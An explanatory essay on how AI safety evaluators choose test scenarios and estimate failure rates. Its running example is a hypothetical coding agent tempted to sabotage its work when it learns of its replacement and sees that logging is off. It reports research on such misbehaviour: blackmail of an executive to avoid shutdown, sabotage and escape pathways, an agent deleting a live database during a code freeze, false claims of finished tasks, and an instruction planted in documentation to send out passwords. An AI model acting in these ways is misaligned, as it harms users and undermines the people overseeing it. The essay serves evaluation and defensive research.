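# Scenario selection and robustness testing in evaluations of AI safety

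## Two kinds of test and the questions they answer

In AI safety evaluation, scenario selection means choosing the situations in which to test a system. Evaluators can't test every situation the system will meet in use, so their choice strongly affects the verdict. Some situations represent everyday use, while robustness testing uses unlikely, harsh ones to find out where the system fails. AI developers do this work, as do public bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and independent organisations such as METR and Apollo Research. The results help developers decide whether to release a model and which safeguards to add.

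Suppose a company wants to use a coding agent on its own software. The agent is a language model that uses tools to read files, run commands and edit code over many steps with little human help. An evaluator tests it twice on the same job, repairing a script that installs software updates.

In the ordinary run, the agent receives a copy of the company's repository (its code and change history), a bug report and the usual tools. It has to find and fix the bug, then send the fix to an engineer for review. In the pressured run, the bug and the tools are the same, but the evaluator has planted a note in the project folder and a settings file. According to the note, the next update will replace the agent with a newer model, so repairing the script will speed up the replacement. The settings file shows that command logging is off and that no engineer will look at the change. The agent now has a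 possible motive to botch the repair and an apparent chance to do so unseen.

A scenario is a described situation (task, tools, instructions, pressures) in which evaluators test a model's behaviour or assess its risk. A reference scenario is one that evaluators judge likely enough in real use to treat the model's behaviour in it as an estimate of what will happen. A stress test is a scenario that evaluators judge unlikely and choose because it is severe or likely to expose a failure.

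### Estimating a rate and searching for a failure

An evaluator uses reference scenarios to learn how often the agent will fail in use, and stress tests to learn whether anything can make it fail. Neither result can replace the other. Suppose, for example, that the agent fails in 20 of 1,000 ordinary repairs, mostly by reporting success when the bug remains, and sabotages the script in 30 of 100 pressured runs.

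The 2% is a forecast, provided that the 1,000 repairs resemble the company's real workload. To turn the 30% into a forecast, the evaluator also needs to know how often a working agent will face its own replacement with the logging off. If that happens in one session in a thousand, this kind of sabotage will occur in about 3 sessions in 10,000, but the rate drops to about 3 in 10 million if it happens in one session in a million. When the dangerous situation is that rare, an ordinary sample of 1,000 real sessions has roughly a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing it, so the evaluator would learn almost nothing about sabotage from 1,000 clean repairs.

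Engineers who test autonomous cars and aircraft systems have a formal version of this distinction. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, describe a system running in a simulated environment that throws disturbances at it. Write x for a whole sequence of disturbances and p(x) for the probability that this sequence occurs in the real environment. *Falsification* is the search for any x that makes the system violate a safety requirement, and p(x) plays no part in it. *Failure probability estimation* adds up the probabilities of all the sequences that lead to a violation:

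P(failure) = sum of p(x) over every x at which the system fails

Corso and colleagues also define an intermediate task, which is to find the most likely failure, the failing x with the highest p(x). They note that falsification is useful for discovering unknown ways of failing, while certification requires the probability of failure.

A language model can respond differently to the same input, so for a coding agent the sum needs one more factor. Let q(x) be the share of runs in scenario x that end in failure. Then:

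P(failure) = sum of p(x) × q(x) over all scenarios x

The pressured run measures q(x) for a single situation. Testing the agent on a sample of real work estimates the whole sum, but common situations dominate that sum, so a rare situation can have a terrible q(x) without noticeably changing the total. Evaluators of AI agents also usually lack p(x). For a car, it can come from traffic data or expert knowledge, but there may be no data on how often an agent will find notes about replacement in a project folder.

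A search that finds no failure is weaker evidence than one that finds a failure. In *Safety by Measurement*, a review of evaluation methods, Grey and Segerie (2025) describe the same asymmetry in tests of abilities, which can confirm that a model has an ability but cannot prove that it lacks one. One sabotaged script shows that the agent can fail in this way, but a hundred honest repairs under pressure don't show what the agent would have done with a different or more convincing note.

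An OpenAI paper on replaying past conversations with an unreleased model, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), describes the same two goals for tests before release. Developers want to see how a model responds under stress in situations that are very unlikely to occur in real traffic, and to characterise its misbehaviours, including how often they will occur in deployment.

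AI papers use the term "reference scenario" less often than words such as "representative" and "production-like", which Williams and colleagues use for material that stands for real use. The term comes from older safety fields, where its meaning varies. The IAEA, the international nuclear agency, uses it for the expected course of events at a waste site. The *ARAMIS project*, a method for process industries such as chemicals, uses it for realistic accidents that analysts choose by weighing frequency against consequences. In the Danish EPA's *Acceptance criteria in Denmark and the EU*, the reference accident is the one whose reach sets the safety distance. AI evaluators who borrow the term therefore need to say which sense they mean. The sense here is close to the nuclear one.

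Stress-test results are easy to misread as rates. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide for policymakers, describes an Anthropic experiment in which a model in a simulated company read fictional emails showing that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. The model tried to blackmail him. Carter Musheno, who wrote the guide, says of such experiments, "These are stress tests, not ordinary interactions," but still treats them as early warnings. That seems right, because the experiment established that the behaviour can occur, and a company about to give a model access to its email would want to know that even without knowing how often it happens.

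### What a model can do and what it tends to do

Evaluators distinguish capability, what a model is able to do, from propensity, what it tends to do. According to Grey and Segerie, testers measure a capability by pushing the model to its limits with extra tools and help, and a propensity by observing its default behaviour. To test the coding agent's capability, an evaluator could openly ask it to hide a fault in the update script and see whether the fault gets past an expert reviewer. A propensity test would check whether the agent hides a fault when nobody has asked it to.

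An agent that sabotages the script has shown both the ability to do so and, at least in that situation, the tendency. When an agent repairs the script honestly, the test doesn't show whether it has no inclination to sabotage or lacks the skill. If it lacks the skill, the result offers little reassurance about next year's model, which may be more capable.

*Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) argues that a good assessment has to test agents in realistic scenarios rather than take the easier route of asking models what they would do. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), which covers 24 models and 904 scenarios, adds the requirement that good behaviour should have some downside for the model, for instance where honesty risks embarrassment or where deferring to a person means giving up a goal. The ordinary repair is realistic, but behaving well in it has almost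 no downside. The pressured repair adds one but is harder to make believable.

In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) ran a more elaborate version of this comparison. They tested four models from Anthropic and OpenAI as research assistants inside a simulated AI company, and looked for sabotage of safety research. They built each scenario from four parts: the aim of the research, the method, whether the research would change or monitor the tested model itself (which they call a replacement threat) or another model, and whether the model worked alone or with a user. They could then change one part at a time to see which made a difference. Two of the models often refused to help. Changing the aim of the research had a large effect on the overall refusal rate, but removing the replacement threat had none.

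An automated grader flagged a few runs as sabotage, but human reviewers checked some of them and judged all of those to be false alarms. Souly and colleagues call this "some evidence" against a propensity to sabotage. That is a fair description of a search that found no confirmed sabotage in a limited set of scenarios, but the result doesn't estimate how often sabotage would occur in real research work.

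### What the evaluator cannot see

Much of the difficulty comes from properties of the model that no test shows directly. A hypothesis about the model is a claim about such a property, for example that the agent sabotages work only when there are no signs of monitoring. The weight of a hypothesis is how likely an evaluator thinks it is, which may be a probability such as 2% or a rougher judgment such as "unlikely".

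Neither an agent of this kind nor a harmless one would do anything suspicious in the ordinary run, where an engineer reviews every change, so that run cannot distinguish them. The pressured run might, if the agent treats the settings file as accurate. Souly and colleagues concede that their own tests could have missed a model that sabotages research only when it is highly confident of escaping detection. Hidden properties like this can also affect which scenarios an evaluator should consider likely.

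Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition, stated or not, that it is being tested, can also affect results. If the agent works out that the evaluator planted the note, its honest repair may show only how it behaves when it knows it is being tested. Models sometimes reveal this awareness in their output. With reasoning switched off, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 12.7% of cases across the scenarios of Souly and colleagues, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 26.5%.

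Such counts are a rough measure, because a model that raises the possibility often carries on as if the situation were real. A model may also be able to tell without ever raising it. When the researchers asked directly, both of these models could distinguish the sabotage scenarios from records of real use.

Evaluation awareness is one threat to external validity, the degree to which a test result holds outside the test, but there are more ordinary ones. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that software maintainers would reject half of the solutions that pass SWE-Bench, a widely used set of software repair tasks. An agent with a high score may therefore be less useful in practice than the score suggests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap" between test results before release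 and performance in the real world.

The two kinds of test need external validity for different claims. A failure rate from reference scenarios has to match the rate in actual use. A stress test only has to show what the agent would do if a rare situation really arose, which is hard to check because of that rarity.

### Probability, severity and plausibility

Evaluators also need to know how much a failure matters, which a pass-or-fail score does not show. Kirgis and colleagues contrast a coding agent that fails through a minor syntax error with one that fails by deleting an entire Git branch (a separate line of work in a repository).

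Suppose a syntax error occurs in one task in 50 and takes an engineer 10 minutes to fix, while a deleted branch occurs in one task in 20,000 and sets the engineer back 4,000 minutes, more than a week's work. Multiplying each failure's probability by its severity, measured here in minutes lost, gives an average loss of 0.2 minutes per task for each. A company would still treat them differently, because it can absorb frequent syntax errors but may miss a deadline over a lost branch. The European Pilot Group, which studied safety cases for nuclear waste, likewise objected that a single risk figure does not distinguish small harms with a high probability from large harms with a low one.

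Writers use "plausibility" to mean either the probability that a scenario will occur or the strength of the evidence that it could happen at all. Two evaluators might both estimate that an agent will encounter a replacement notice in one session in 10,000, one by counting such notices in a year of logs and the other by guessing. The first has much stronger evidence and should be slower to change the estimate.

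Published assessments often give the judgment in words. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) includes a scenario in which an engineer gives a coding agent access privileges on near-production systems without adequately reviewing its work. It rates this scenario "moderately plausible" if there are no additional defences. A reader can use that rating to rank scenarios but cannot put it into the formula for P(failure).

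### The order of the work

An evaluator first lists scenarios and sorts them by plausibility. Where records of real use exist, the evaluator replays them with the new model to estimate how often it fails. Where no records exist, as with a new product or a new kind of access, the evaluator has to build realistic scenarios by hand. The evaluator then runs stress tests aimed at the failures that would do the most damage. After that, the evaluator assigns weights to hypotheses about the model's internal workings and checks whether those weights change the earlier judgment of which scenarios matter. Finally, the evaluator writes the report and revises the list of scenarios as evidence arrives from actual use.

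## Listing scenarios and sorting them by plausibility

The company's engineers can easily name the everyday situations the coding agent will face, such as a bug report with missing details. Fewer people would think of a hostile instruction hidden in a software library's documentation, and the situation that does the most damage may be one nobody has thought of. Evaluators therefore collect candidates from several sources before deciding which to test.

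### Asking the people who do the work

*Towards Apples to Apples for AI Evaluations* (Choong, Greene and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure for turning practitioners' knowledge into test scenarios. The researchers, from the US standards agency NIST and Carnegie Mellon University, tried it on financial services. They started with a worksheet that has six fields: the use case (a specific business need that AI should meet), the sector, the users, the intended outcomes, the expected impacts (good and bad), and the measures of performance. "Users" includes people who are affected by the system but never use it themselves, such as loan applicants.

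After a pilot with experts in healthcare, content moderation and intelligence analysis, the researchers sent the worksheet to 17 financial specialists. They then met the specialists online, usually for about an hour and with two to four people from the same organisation. They asked for each organisation's "top" uses of AI and deliberately left "top" undefined. Six use cases emerged: cyber defence, developer productivity, gathering evidence of financial crime, filing reports of suspicious activity, writing credit memos, and supporting call-centre staff.

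A language model, Claude Sonnet 4, then expanded the six use cases in three steps:

1. It wrote a title and a one-sentence description for each scenario.
2. It added the users, outcomes, benefits, risks and performance measures, with NIST's list of generative-AI risks as a reference.
3. It wrote a narrative of the situation and an objective for the testers.

The researchers reviewed the output after every step and adjusted their prompts before going on. Otherwise, an unrealistic title could have led to a long, convincing but equally unrealistic story. They ended up with 107 scenarios.

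For the coding agent, developer productivity is the natural starting point. Suppose an engineer says that the agent mostly repairs small faults overnight. The scenario's title might be "Overnight repair of the update script". The direct user is the engineer who reads the result in the morning, and the indirect users are the customers who install the update. The main risk is that a faulty update reaches those customers. The narrative describes the repository and the tools, and the objective is to test whether the agent reports failed repairs as failed.

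The procedure keeps scenarios close to real work, but it misses whatever the specialists in the meeting leave out. They described only internal uses, none of which involved customers directly. Choong and colleagues suggest that the specialists may have hesitated to discuss customer-facing uses, or that a cautious industry has held back from them. The "top" uses were those with a large potential impact on the organisation, often through gains in productivity or efficiency, and these aren't necessarily the uses with the most potential for harm. Each use case produced about 18 scenarios, so the set doesn't show which situations are common. The researchers have written a rubric for judging whether a scenario is ready for use but haven't yet tested it formally.

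### Threat models and incident records

A threat model starts from a harm and works backwards to the steps that could lead to it. Anthropic's risk reports on sabotage by its own models list eight such pathways:

- deliberately poor work across safety research in general
- deliberately poor work on particular safety projects
- hidden weaknesses in code that a future misaligned model could exploit
- tampering with the training data of future models
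- escape from the company's systems, followed by independent operation
- an unauthorised copy that keeps running inside the company
- sabotage of research at other major AI developers
- sabotage of decisions inside major governments

To become a scenario, a pathway needs a task, tools and pressures. To test for hidden weaknesses in code, an evaluator might have the agent repair the part of the update script that checks whether an update is genuine. The evaluator then looks for a flaw that lets forged updates through. The same pathway could produce dozens of other scenarios, so the evaluator has to choose among them.

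European rules leave that choice largely to the developer. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI commit to developing scenarios for each systemic risk they identify, but the Code requires only that the number of scenarios and their level of detail be appropriate. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) notes that loss of control is one of four risks these companies must always assess. The other three are cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

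*Pressure Reveals Character* drew its scenarios from threat models, which depend on theories of what a dangerous system might do, from records of what has already gone wrong, and from the experience of red teams (testers who attack a system on purpose). It cites 233 entries for 2024 in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, up 56% from 2023.

*Beyond Benchmark Islands* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) recounts an incident that closely fits the coding agent. An AI coding agent deleted a live database with records of more than a thousand users during a code freeze (a ban on changes), despite instructions to get human approval first. An evaluator can recreate this almost directly by giving the agent a repair that would go faster with a change to the live database, declaring a freeze, and leaving the agent's access in place.

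Incident records over-represent harms that someone noticed and was willing to publish. A deleted database is easy to notice, but a subtle flaw in an update script might never be recorded, or might be recorded as an ordinary human mistake.

### Harms without precedent

People who plan only from records tend to assume that the worst event so far is the worst that can happen. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, call this the Lucretius problem, a term they take from the writer Nassim Taleb. They divide catastrophes into those that people have observed, those imagined but not observed, and those nobody has imagined yet. They propose deliberately moving events from the third group into the second through repeated rounds of storytelling and estimation.

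They model this on American terrorism insurance. In one exercise, insurers had to estimate their losses from a car bomb at a named street corner in Atlanta. The bomb contained 100 pounds of explosive and a stated quantity of radioactive caesium, which the wind carried about 10 kilometres north-east. No such attack has ever happened, but the scenario is detailed enough for an insurer to look up which of its policies cover buildings and workers in the affected area.

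For AI, Carpenter and colleagues propose a loop of six steps:

1. An agency writes a detailed story of one catastrophe.
2. A community of underwriters, people with experience in pricing risks, estimates how likely it is and how much it would cost.
3. Meanwhile, the underwriters update their estimates for events that have really happened.
4. The agency combines the two sets of estimates.
5. It publishes the story and the revised figures.
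6. It writes the next story, and the process repeats.

The people who write the scenarios should be independent of the people who judge how plausible they are, because someone who has spent weeks making a story convincing is badly placed to judge how likely it is.

Carpenter and colleagues also work out what an analyst loses by skipping the exercise. Let λ be the yearly frequency of an imagined catastrophe, ξ its average cost, and π the probability that the analyst would have taken it into account anyway. On average, the analyst's estimate of yearly losses is then too low by:

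(1 − π) × λ × ξ

A catastrophe that occurs once in 50 years and does $10 billion in damage costs an average of $200 million a year. An analyst with a one-in-four chance of considering it will, on average, leave out $150 million of that yearly cost.

This result depends on the underwriters being right on average, and nobody can check their estimates because the event has never happened. Carpenter and colleagues allow for errors that cancel out, which only make the estimate less certain, and separately consider anxious underwriters who overestimate the risk of a catastrophe. Vivid detail could easily lead underwriters to do this. The chance of a bomb at one particular corner on one particular morning is practically zero, so an underwriter has to estimate how often similar attacks happen, and the details of the story help little with that. The insurance exercise itself avoids this difficulty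 because its questions are mainly about losses.

Evaluators speculating about the coding agent might come up with a scenario in which the agent receives an apparently genuine government order to put surveillance code into the update and hide it from the engineers. They would not get this idea from logs or incident records.

### How complete is the list?

No evaluator can prove that a list of scenarios is complete, since the missing entries are ones nobody has thought of. Choong and colleagues say that even an exhaustive list of use cases would be extremely hard to obtain and maintain, because the uses of AI keep changing. An evaluator can still measure how much of a stated scope the list covers.

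In *Ontology-Based Contextual AI Evaluations (OB-CAIE) Methodology*, Hollek, Zargham and Kumar (2026) propose that experts first map the subject's concepts and the relations between them, and state what lies outside the evaluation. The experts then break broad requirements into criteria that a tester can check against a single response. For example, a chatbot that advises the public during a measles outbreak must ask about a person's vaccination status when it doesn't know it. Each criterion is weighted by the consequences of failure, and coverage is the weighted share of criteria that the tests exercise.

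Suppose the chatbot has three criteria with weights of 6, 3 and 1, and vaccination status has the weight of 6. Tests that exercise only the other two cover two thirds of the criteria but only 40% of the weight. The weighted figure is useful, but it can't account for a criterion that the experts left off the map, so tests could reach 100% coverage even if the map is missing something important.

Qi and colleagues used a simpler grid to look for gaps, rating how well seven well-known AI benchmarks covered eight aspects of real use. They judged that none meaningfully covered social context, such as pressure from a colleague or a superior. The ratings are the researchers' own judgment, but an aspect that all seven benchmarks miss is an obvious place to look for new scenarios.

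Evaluators could estimate how many scenarios they have missed by borrowing a method ecologists use to count animals. Two teams list scenarios separately. If one team finds 40, the other finds 30, and 20 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 40 × 30 / 20 = 60. Together the teams have found 50, so about 10 are probably missing. The estimate assumes that the teams work independently and that every scenario is equally easy to find. Teams that have read the same papers, or used the same language model to generate ideas, will overlap too much and underestimate how many scenarios are missing, so the estimated total is best read as a minimum.

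Evaluators can also check the list against actual use. If most of the surprises in the agent's first months match no scenario on it, the list was poor, even if it looked thorough.

### How banks and nuclear engineers sort scenarios

Bank supervisors such as the European Central Bank want stress tests to use scenarios that are severe but still plausible. Severity is fairly easy to measure, for example by the fall in economic output or the bank's loss of capital. For plausibility, supervisors can ask how far a scenario departs from past experience. Breuer, Jandačka and colleagues (2009), in *How to Find Plausible, Severe, and Useful Stress Scenarios*, use a standard statistical distance for this:

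d = √((r − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (r − μ))

Here r is the list of values in the scenario (output, unemployment, interest rates and so on), μ is the list of their averages, and Σ describes how much each one varies and how they move together. With a single variable, d is the number of standard deviations from the average. If output grows by 1.5% a year on average with a standard deviation of 2 points, a fall of 4.5% has a distance of 3. With several variables, d also depends on whether they move together in the usual way, so a deep recession with rising unemployment has a smaller distance than an equally deep recession with falling unemployment.

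The analyst sets a maximum distance and searches within it for the scenario that costs the bank most. This prevents the analyst from choosing a frightening but wildly improbable scenario, or overlooking one that is worse than the chosen scenario and just as plausible. Corso and colleagues describe the reverse search for cars and aircraft, which considers only scenarios that end in failure and finds the most likely one.

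Nuclear engineers sort accidents by how often they expect them. A *design-basis* accident is one that the plant's safety systems must be able to handle. A *beyond-design-basis* accident is rarer, and engineers examine it to see whether they can limit the damage. NEI 18-04, an American industry guideline that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has endorsed for advanced reactors, sets these cut-offs:

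| Category | Expected frequency per plant per year |
|---|---|
| Anticipated events | 1 in 100 or more |
| Design-basis events | between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 |
| Beyond-design-basis events | between 1 in 2 million and 1 in 10,000 |

Event frequencies are uncertain. When an event's range of uncertainty crosses a cut-off, engineers compare the event with the requirements on both sides.

Precise cut-offs don't protect against a bad estimate. Engineers had prepared the Fukushima Daiichi plant for a tsunami of about 6 metres, but the one that struck in March 2011 was more than twice as high.

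AI evaluators can't copy these numerical methods. The distance formula needs a long series of data, and none exists for agents' attempts to sabotage their work. There is also no obvious way to measure the distance between two written scenarios. Nuclear engineers can estimate the frequency of a rare accident from the failure rates of pumps and valves, but a language model has no parts with known failure rates, and its developer may replace it within months.

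The separation of severity from plausibility and the rule for borderline cases do carry over. An evaluator could also imitate the bank method by setting a minimum standard of realism and choosing the most damaging scenario that meets it. Part of the frequency problem is easier to solve. How often an agent *sabotages* its work may be unknown, but how often it works during a code freeze or with the logging off depends on the company's own routines, and the company may have years of records about those.

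### Asking people how plausible a scenario is

Where there are no records, evaluators can ask people to rate how plausible scenarios are. *Pressure Reveals Character* recruited 100 participants with specialised AI experience through Prolific, a company that supplies people for online studies. They rated 100 of the paper's scenarios on scales from 1 to 5, with five raters for each scenario. "Plausibility" meant how likely the scenario was to occur in real use of AI.

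| Quality rated | Mean score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity of the user's intent | 4.35 | 0.42 |
| Relevance | 4.23 | 0.44 |
| Fit with the behaviour under test | 4.17 | 0.57 |
| Naturalness | 3.91 | 0.44 |
| Plausibility | 3.86 | 0.46 |

Plausibility received the lowest of the five scores, an average of 3.86. The researchers explain that some scenarios are deliberate attacks, such as attempts to trick the model out of its safety rules, and were never intended as examples of typical use. That explanation is reasonable, but it means the average combines ordinary conversations with stress tests, which an evaluator would want to separate. The study's figure for "overall realism", 4.10, is the mean of all five scores. The scores for clarity and relevance raise it, although a scenario can be clear without being plausible.

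Ratings of this kind are good for weeding out scenarios that nobody finds believable, but they are much weaker as estimates of frequency. A score of 4 could mean that something happens every day or every year, and five raters can agree on it with quite different frequencies in mind. The ratings also depend on the raters' experience. Someone who uses chatbots daily can judge whether a user would plausibly exaggerate their credentials to win an argument, but may have no idea how often a software company turns off its logging.

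### Grading the evidence

Uuk and colleagues use "plausibility" to mean the strength and direction of the evidence, and state that it is not a probability. They examined 19 studies of eight properties that threat models connect with loss of control over AI. Some studies bear on several properties, so they had 25 combinations of study and property to grade.

Three of the researchers independently graded each combination on three questions:

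- Does the test really measure the property?
- Does it cover all the important aspects of the property?
- Do the results hold outside the experiment?

The possible grades were "reasonable", "proceed with caution" and "insufficient". The majority grade decided the verdict, except that a single "insufficient" made the evidence "speculative". If most grades were "proceed with caution", the property was "weakly plausible" when the study found evidence for it and "weakly implausible" when it found evidence against it. If most were "reasonable", the property was "highly plausible" or "highly implausible". The researchers then combined the results for each property and estimated how the verdicts would change with a stricter or more generous grader.

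| Property | Studies | Strict | Actual grading | Generous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency (planning and acting independently) | 3 | Speculative | Weakly plausible | Highly plausible |
| Autonomous replication (making and maintaining copies of itself) | 2 | Speculative | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Goal misgeneralisation (pursuing a wrong goal that looked right in training) | 1 | Speculative | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible |
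| Persuasion | 2 | Speculative | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how training scores behaviour) | 2 | Speculative | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation | 2 | Speculative | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness (knowledge of itself and its circumstances) | 6 | Highly implausible | Weakly implausible | Weakly plausible |
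| Strategic deception | 7 | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible | Highly plausible |

A generous grader would rate all eight properties as at least weakly plausible, while a strict one would give that rating only to strategic deception. The rating for situational awareness would even change from plausible to implausible, because graders disagree about what the tests measure. A model that recognises a public test may only have memorised it.

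None of the 25 combinations received a rating of "reasonable" for whether it would hold outside the experiment. The two studies of self-preservation show why. Both put models in an artificial crisis and explicitly told them about a threat to their goals or existence. In one study, the suspicious behaviour became much rarer when the researchers removed the information about the threat. A model might also have been playing a role or following what looked like an instruction.

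The labels hide important differences. Seven studies examined strategic deception and only one examined goal misgeneralisation, but both count as weakly plausible. Under the rule about "insufficient" grades, a striking result from a flawed experiment gets the same label as no result. Uuk and colleagues mention this loss of information. They also mention that their selection favoured influential studies, so it probably over-represents dramatic positive findings.

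An evaluator also can't infer from these grades how often a behaviour occurs. An experiment might show conclusively that an agent sabotages its work under one set of conditions, which would make the property "highly plausible" even if those conditions arise once in a million sessions. A common behaviour can also be graded "speculative" because nobody has studied it well.

The grades cover systems available up to mid-2025, and Uuk and colleagues warn that newer systems have already overtaken these. The grade of "weakly implausible" for situational awareness may be the most outdated, because two newer Claude models could distinguish the sabotage tests of Souly and colleagues from real use. This ability is only one part of situational awareness, but it is evidence against the grade.

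### Sampling by frequency and severity

After sorting the scenarios, the evaluator has to decide how many test runs each one gets. Qi and colleagues propose a framework for this called HAAF. It divides the possible situations into regions by features such as task type, tools and severity of consequences. For each region, the evaluator estimates how often similar situations arise in practice and how harmful a failure would be. Evidence can come from deployment logs, incident reports, red-team collections and expert judgment.

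Qi and colleagues then describe the ideal set of scenarios, Q, as the one with the highest value of:

α × coverage + β × risk + η × combinations − γ × redundancy

A set of scenarios scores higher on coverage if it is varied, and higher on risk if it includes situations with severe consequences. It scores higher on combinations if it includes scenarios with several pressures at once, such as a deadline together with a broken tool, because real failures often have more than one cause. Near-duplicates lower the score through the redundancy term. The Greek letters are the weights the evaluator gives each term. Qi and colleagues present the formula as a design principle rather than a fixed recipe, and an evaluator who changes the weights will get a different set.

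Evaluators also need to weight the results. If each scenario's weight matches its frequency in use, the weighted average estimates performance in use. If severe scenarios get extra weight, the average measures risk and no longer predicts how often the agent will fail.

The framework's own trial shows how weighting by severity changes the failure rate. Qi and colleagues ran a small open model, Qwen3-8B, through 24 scenarios with severity scores from 1 to 5. It failed 4 of them, or 16.7%. Those four accounted for 17 of the 81 severity points, or 21%, because they were relatively serious. After the researchers added two safeguards, the model failed one scenario, which was 4.2% of the scenarios and 6.2% of the points. These figures don't reflect how often the scenarios occur in real use, because the researchers invented all of them and ran them in a sandbox (an isolated test environment). They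 say the next step is to use deployment logs.

With known frequencies, an evaluator can test a rare situation heavily and correct for it afterwards. Suppose that one of the coding agent's sessions in 1,000 takes place during a code freeze with access to the live database. A sample of 1,000 runs in natural proportions would contain about one such session. The evaluator instead runs 800 ordinary sessions, of which 16 fail (2%), and 200 freeze sessions, of which 10 fail (5%). Simply pooling them gives 26 failures in 1,000, or 2.6%, which is too high as a forecast. With the correct frequencies, the rate is:

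0.999 × 2% + 0.001 × 5% ≈ 2.003%

The total is still close to 2%, but the evaluator now also knows that about one session in 20,000 will end in a failure during a freeze.

### Sorting six scenarios for the coding agent

Suppose the company expects 100,000 sessions a year. Its evaluators classify a scenario as a reference scenario if they expect it to occur at least 10 times a year, and as a stress test otherwise. Another company might reasonably set this cut-off at 1 or 100. The evaluators also score the severity of a failure from 1 to 5.

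| Scenario | Expected per year | Evidence for the frequency | Severity | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bug report doesn't explain how to reproduce the fault | 20,000 | Two years of bug reports | 1 | Reference |
| An unrelated test blocks the repair, and the agent could switch the test off | 2,000 | Session logs | 2 | Reference |
| A code freeze is in force, but the agent can change the live database | 100 | Release calendar and access records | 5 | Reference, with extra runs |
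| The documentation of a software library contains a planted instruction to send out passwords | 2 | Attacks on other companies | 5 | Stress test |
| An apparently genuine government order demands hidden surveillance code | No estimate | None | 5 | Stress test |
| The agent reads that a new model will replace it, and the logging is off | 0.5 or 40 | Disputed | 5 | Disputed |

These frequencies measure how often the situation arises, whether or not the agent handles it well. Multiplying them by the severity scores would be a mistake, because a 5 on the severity scale might be ten thousand times as bad as a 1, rather than five times. The incomplete bug report would get 20,000 points and the code freeze only 500. The evaluators therefore keep the columns separate and give the code freeze many more runs than its frequency alone would justify.

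The estimate of two planted-instruction attacks a year is less certain than it looks, because attackers choose when to strike and copy methods that work. The rate could rise to 200 a year once somebody publishes a successful attack, so the evaluators need to review this estimate more often than the one for bug reports.

Two evaluators, Maria and Jonas, disagree about the replacement notice but accept the same basic facts. The company changes models several times a year and keeps its plans for each change in the agent's repository, so about one session in 200 includes such a notice. Logging is off in about one session in 1,000, or 100 sessions a year.

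Maria treats the notice and the missing logs as unrelated. She expects one in 200 of the year's 100 unlogged sessions to include a notice, or one session every two years, so she calls the scenario a stress test. Jonas remembers that engineers often restart the logging system on the same night they change models. He thinks about 40 of the 100 unlogged sessions include a notice, which would make this a reference scenario. Their estimates differ by a factor of 80, though neither of them made an arithmetic error or assumed anything about the agent's intentions.

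They can settle most of this by comparing the dates of last year's logging failures with the dates of the model changes. If nobody kept those records, it would be sensible to follow the nuclear rule for borderline cases. The evaluators would include the situation among the reference scenarios in Jonas's mild form, where the notice is one file among hundreds, and also run a harsher version as a stress test. The company could also forbid model changes while the logging is off, which would make the scenario rarer whichever of them is right.

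## Estimating failure rates from replayed user conversations

A company with records of past use can draw some of its reference scenarios from them instead of writing every one by hand. Past sessions contain vague bug reports and blocked tests in roughly the proportions that occur in real use. The evaluator can give the same requests to the new model and count its failures. OpenAI calls its version of this method Deployment Simulation, and Williams and colleagues checked its forecasts against what several models later did in ChatGPT.

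### The five steps

Suppose model Y is in use and model X is about to replace it.

1. The evaluator takes a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with Y. For each message, the evaluator keeps the conversation up to that point (the *prefix*) and removes everything after it.
2. Model X writes the next reply to each prefix, in a setting as close as possible to the real product.
3. The evaluator runs an automated audit of the replies to look for new kinds of misbehaviour.
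4. The evaluator adds any new kinds to the list of known ones, settles on a grading procedure for each, and counts how often each one occurs. These rates are the forecast.
5. After release, the evaluator applies the same graders to X's real conversations and reports how good the forecast was.

Williams and colleagues write r_c(X → Y) for the rate of misbehaviour c when X answers prefixes from Y's traffic, and r_c(X) for its rate once X is in use. The arrow runs from the model that writes the replies to the model whose users supplied the prompts. The method uses the first rate as an estimate of the second:

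r_c(X → Y) ≈ r_c(X)

For example, GPT-5.4 produced about 25 hateful replies per 100,000 prefixes from GPT-5.2's traffic, so the forecast for GPT-5.4 in use was the same rate. In the formula for P(failure), the sample of real traffic replaces p(x), which evaluators of AI agents usually don't have.

The replay covers only one reply per conversation, and the user never reacts to it. The earlier replies come from Y, so X may have to continue a conversation it would have handled differently. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns. The forecast could still miss a failure that builds up over a long exchange with X.

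### The test on four releases

The researchers used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each were with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Of the 20 categories they tracked, eleven concern content that OpenAI's policies forbid, such as hate speech or help with violent crime. Most of the others concern deception or evasion, such as claiming to have finished a task when the model hasn't. Another model, GPT-5 Thinking, graded the final reply in each conversation.

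The forecasts for the earlier releases were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers publicly registered their forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. Because the model was already out by then, OpenAI couldn't have used the new forecasts to decide whether to release it. The March forecasts were less successful and did not significantly outperform either of the two simpler methods used for comparison.

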